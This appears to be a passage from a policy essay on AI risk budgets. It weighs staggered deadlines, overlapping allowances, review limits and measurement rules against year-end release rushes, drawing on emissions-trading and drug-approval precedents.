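### Staggered end dates

If developers' windows ended on different dates, assessors wouldn't get everyone's late models at once. Southern California tried staggering in RECLAIM, a market in permits to emit smog-forming gases. It put both facilities' compliance periods and the permits on two overlapping cycles.

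Holland and Moore (2008), in *When to Pollute, When to Abate?*, conclude that staggering the facilities' compliance dates makes no difference by itself, because firms can trade and a permit is therefore worth the same to all of them whenever their compliance years end. The overlap in the permits' periods of validity does matter, because a firm that runs short of permits from one cycle can use those from the other. RECLAIM facilities used a considerable proportion of the other cycle's permits. In the version published in 2012, however, Holland and Moore describe the statistical support for their theory as weak and inconclusive.

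Permits for earlier years were still much cheaper. South Coast AQMD (2006), the regional air quality agency, reported prices of $1,195 a ton for 2004 nitrogen oxide permits, $3,630 for 2005 permits and $10,193 for 2010 permits. Traders may have expected tighter limits by 2010, so the difference in dates may not explain the whole gap. Cheap permits also didn't always lead to more pollution. In the 2008 compliance year, facilities emitted 22% less nitrogen oxide than their permits allowed, according to South Coast AQMD (2010), although the recession may have contributed. European firms likewise left carbon allowances unused.

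An AI authority probably wouldn't let developers trade risk allowances, so staggered end dates would do more to weaken the rush than they do in Holland and Moore's model. But each developer would still have its own deadline, and companies might release models through a partner whose budget period had just begun. A developer with a new allowance might also hurry to release while a rival had none left.

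Overlapping allowances would do more to weaken the rush. Suppose the developer in the ledger got 0.5% each January and 0.5% each July, with each half valid for a year. If it always used the older half first, it would lose 0.2% on 31 December and 0.2% on 30 June, instead of 0.4% at once. The most any developer could use within a few days would fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, or to about 1.1% with twelve monthly instalments. Overlapping allowances are a looser limit than a rolling window, because a developer could still take on up to 2.0% over a full year after saving for a year. They need more bookkeeping than a single yearly allowance, but no better estimates of risk.

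If the authority did allow trading, it would also have to decide what happened to a developer's allowance when the developer closed. Critics of RECLAIM said that plant closures left a glut of permits and weakened the incentive for other facilities to cut pollution, according to LexBlog's *SCAQMD's Historic RECLAIM Program Sunset Faces Questions on the Horizon* (2019). Cancelling a closed developer's allowance would avoid this.

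### Limits on reviews and releases

The authority could also leave the budget alone and make rushed reviews harder.

One way to weaken the rush is to set a minimum review time. If assessors must have a model for at least 90 days, a developer that wants to release it on 31 December has to submit it by 2 October. That protects testing time and rules out last-minute decisions to submit. But developers might flood the assessors by submitting everything they had by 2 October and deciding in December what to release. A non-refundable charge for each submission would discourage this. The authority would also need an exception for urgent safety fixes and a rule for which changes to a model count as a new release.

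A limit on the risk of each release prevents any single high-risk release. With a limit of 0.3%, the developer couldn't use its leftover 0.4% on one model, but it could release a 0.3% model and a 0.1% model on the same day. It could also split one large upgrade into two smaller ones, so the assessors would have to estimate their combined risk.

Siemroth recommends auditing only large spending in most cases, to save on audit costs. The agency in the model responds by spending up to the amount that would trigger an audit. If an AI authority gave a second review only to releases above 0.1%, it should likewise expect many charges just below 0.1%. Siemroth also describes a 2019 model by Malenko in which an agency pays for small projects from a budget that refills over time, while the organisation audits and funds large ones directly. An AI authority could similarly use a rolling budget for small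 releases and decide separately on each large one.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for rushed drug reviews. One is to require regulators to spread their approvals more evenly. The other is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in a busy period get another review before the final go-ahead. The researchers are cautious about the benefits, because regulators may be too strict in general and faster approval helps some patients. But they argue that even then, there would be no good reason to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to be near approval at the end of a month or year.

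Under smoothing, the overloaded AI panel in the earlier example would finish reviewing two of its six models in December, two in January and two in February. This would protect the quality of the reviews, but developers would still want to use their expiring allowance. If the authority deducted the charge at release, they would compete for the first places in the queue. Deducting it at submission would instead make them rush to submit, perhaps before finishing their own tests.

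A second review would have to happen before release, since the authority can't recall a model whose weights are public. It would require a separate team and delay good models along with bad ones. The delay would at least give developers a reason to avoid the busy weeks. But the first team might become less careful if it knew somebody else would check its work.

### Better measurement

None of these designs works if the charges are wrong. McAllister's *Enforcing Cap-and-Trade* compares RECLAIM with the Acid Rain Program, a national market for sulphur dioxide from power plants. In the national program, monitors in smokestacks covered about 96% of emissions, and computers checked the hourly data. From 1995 to 2007, only 23 of about 3,500 generating units had to pay a penalty for exceeding their limits. RECLAIM had similar rules on paper, but the local agency said that monitoring and enforcement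 took an "enormous amount of resources". Catastrophic AI risk can't be measured directly the way smokestack emissions can, so enforcing an AI risk budget would be more like enforcing RECLAIM than the national program, and probably harder still.

When a monitor fails, the Acid Rain Program fills the gap with a deliberately high estimate, and raises that estimate as more data are missing. An AI authority could apply the same two rules when a developer ends its tests early. But the rules would be weakest in December, because a developer with 0.4% about to expire loses nothing if it is charged 0.2% instead of 0.1%. They would work better with a rolling window or a fee, because a higher charge would then leave the developer worse off in any month.

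Under the other rule, plants that go over their limits pay a fine, and the government deducts the excess from their limit for the next year. If an AI authority treated late increases in a risk estimate this way, developers would have less reason to keep a large reserve until the end of the year. The authority would need the fine as well as the deduction, because otherwise a developer could borrow from next year's allowance whenever it ran out.

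### What a fixed window does well

A fixed window is easy to audit because the books close once a year and everyone agrees which charges belong in them. It also sets a clear date for reviewing the evidence and for elected officials to decide how much risk to allow. Liebman and Mahoney count political control among the benefits of short budgets, noting that the US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time but sets no such limit for other purposes. A deadline can also push delayed projects through, they say, but that would be a drawback in a risk budget.

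An authority could keep the yearly date without resetting the budget. It would count charges over a rolling twelve months, and every December it would publish audited accounts and set the next year's limit.

This would still leave some reason to rush at year-end. Suppose developers expect the limit to fall from 1.0% to 0.8% on 1 January. The developer in the ledger, with 0.6% already charged, would have its room cut from 0.4% to 0.2%, so it has a reason to release something in December. If it used the whole 0.4%, though, it would start the new year over the limit. It could release nothing until March, and then only a model with a risk of 0.1% or less. The authority could weaken that December incentive by lowering the limit in small monthly steps.
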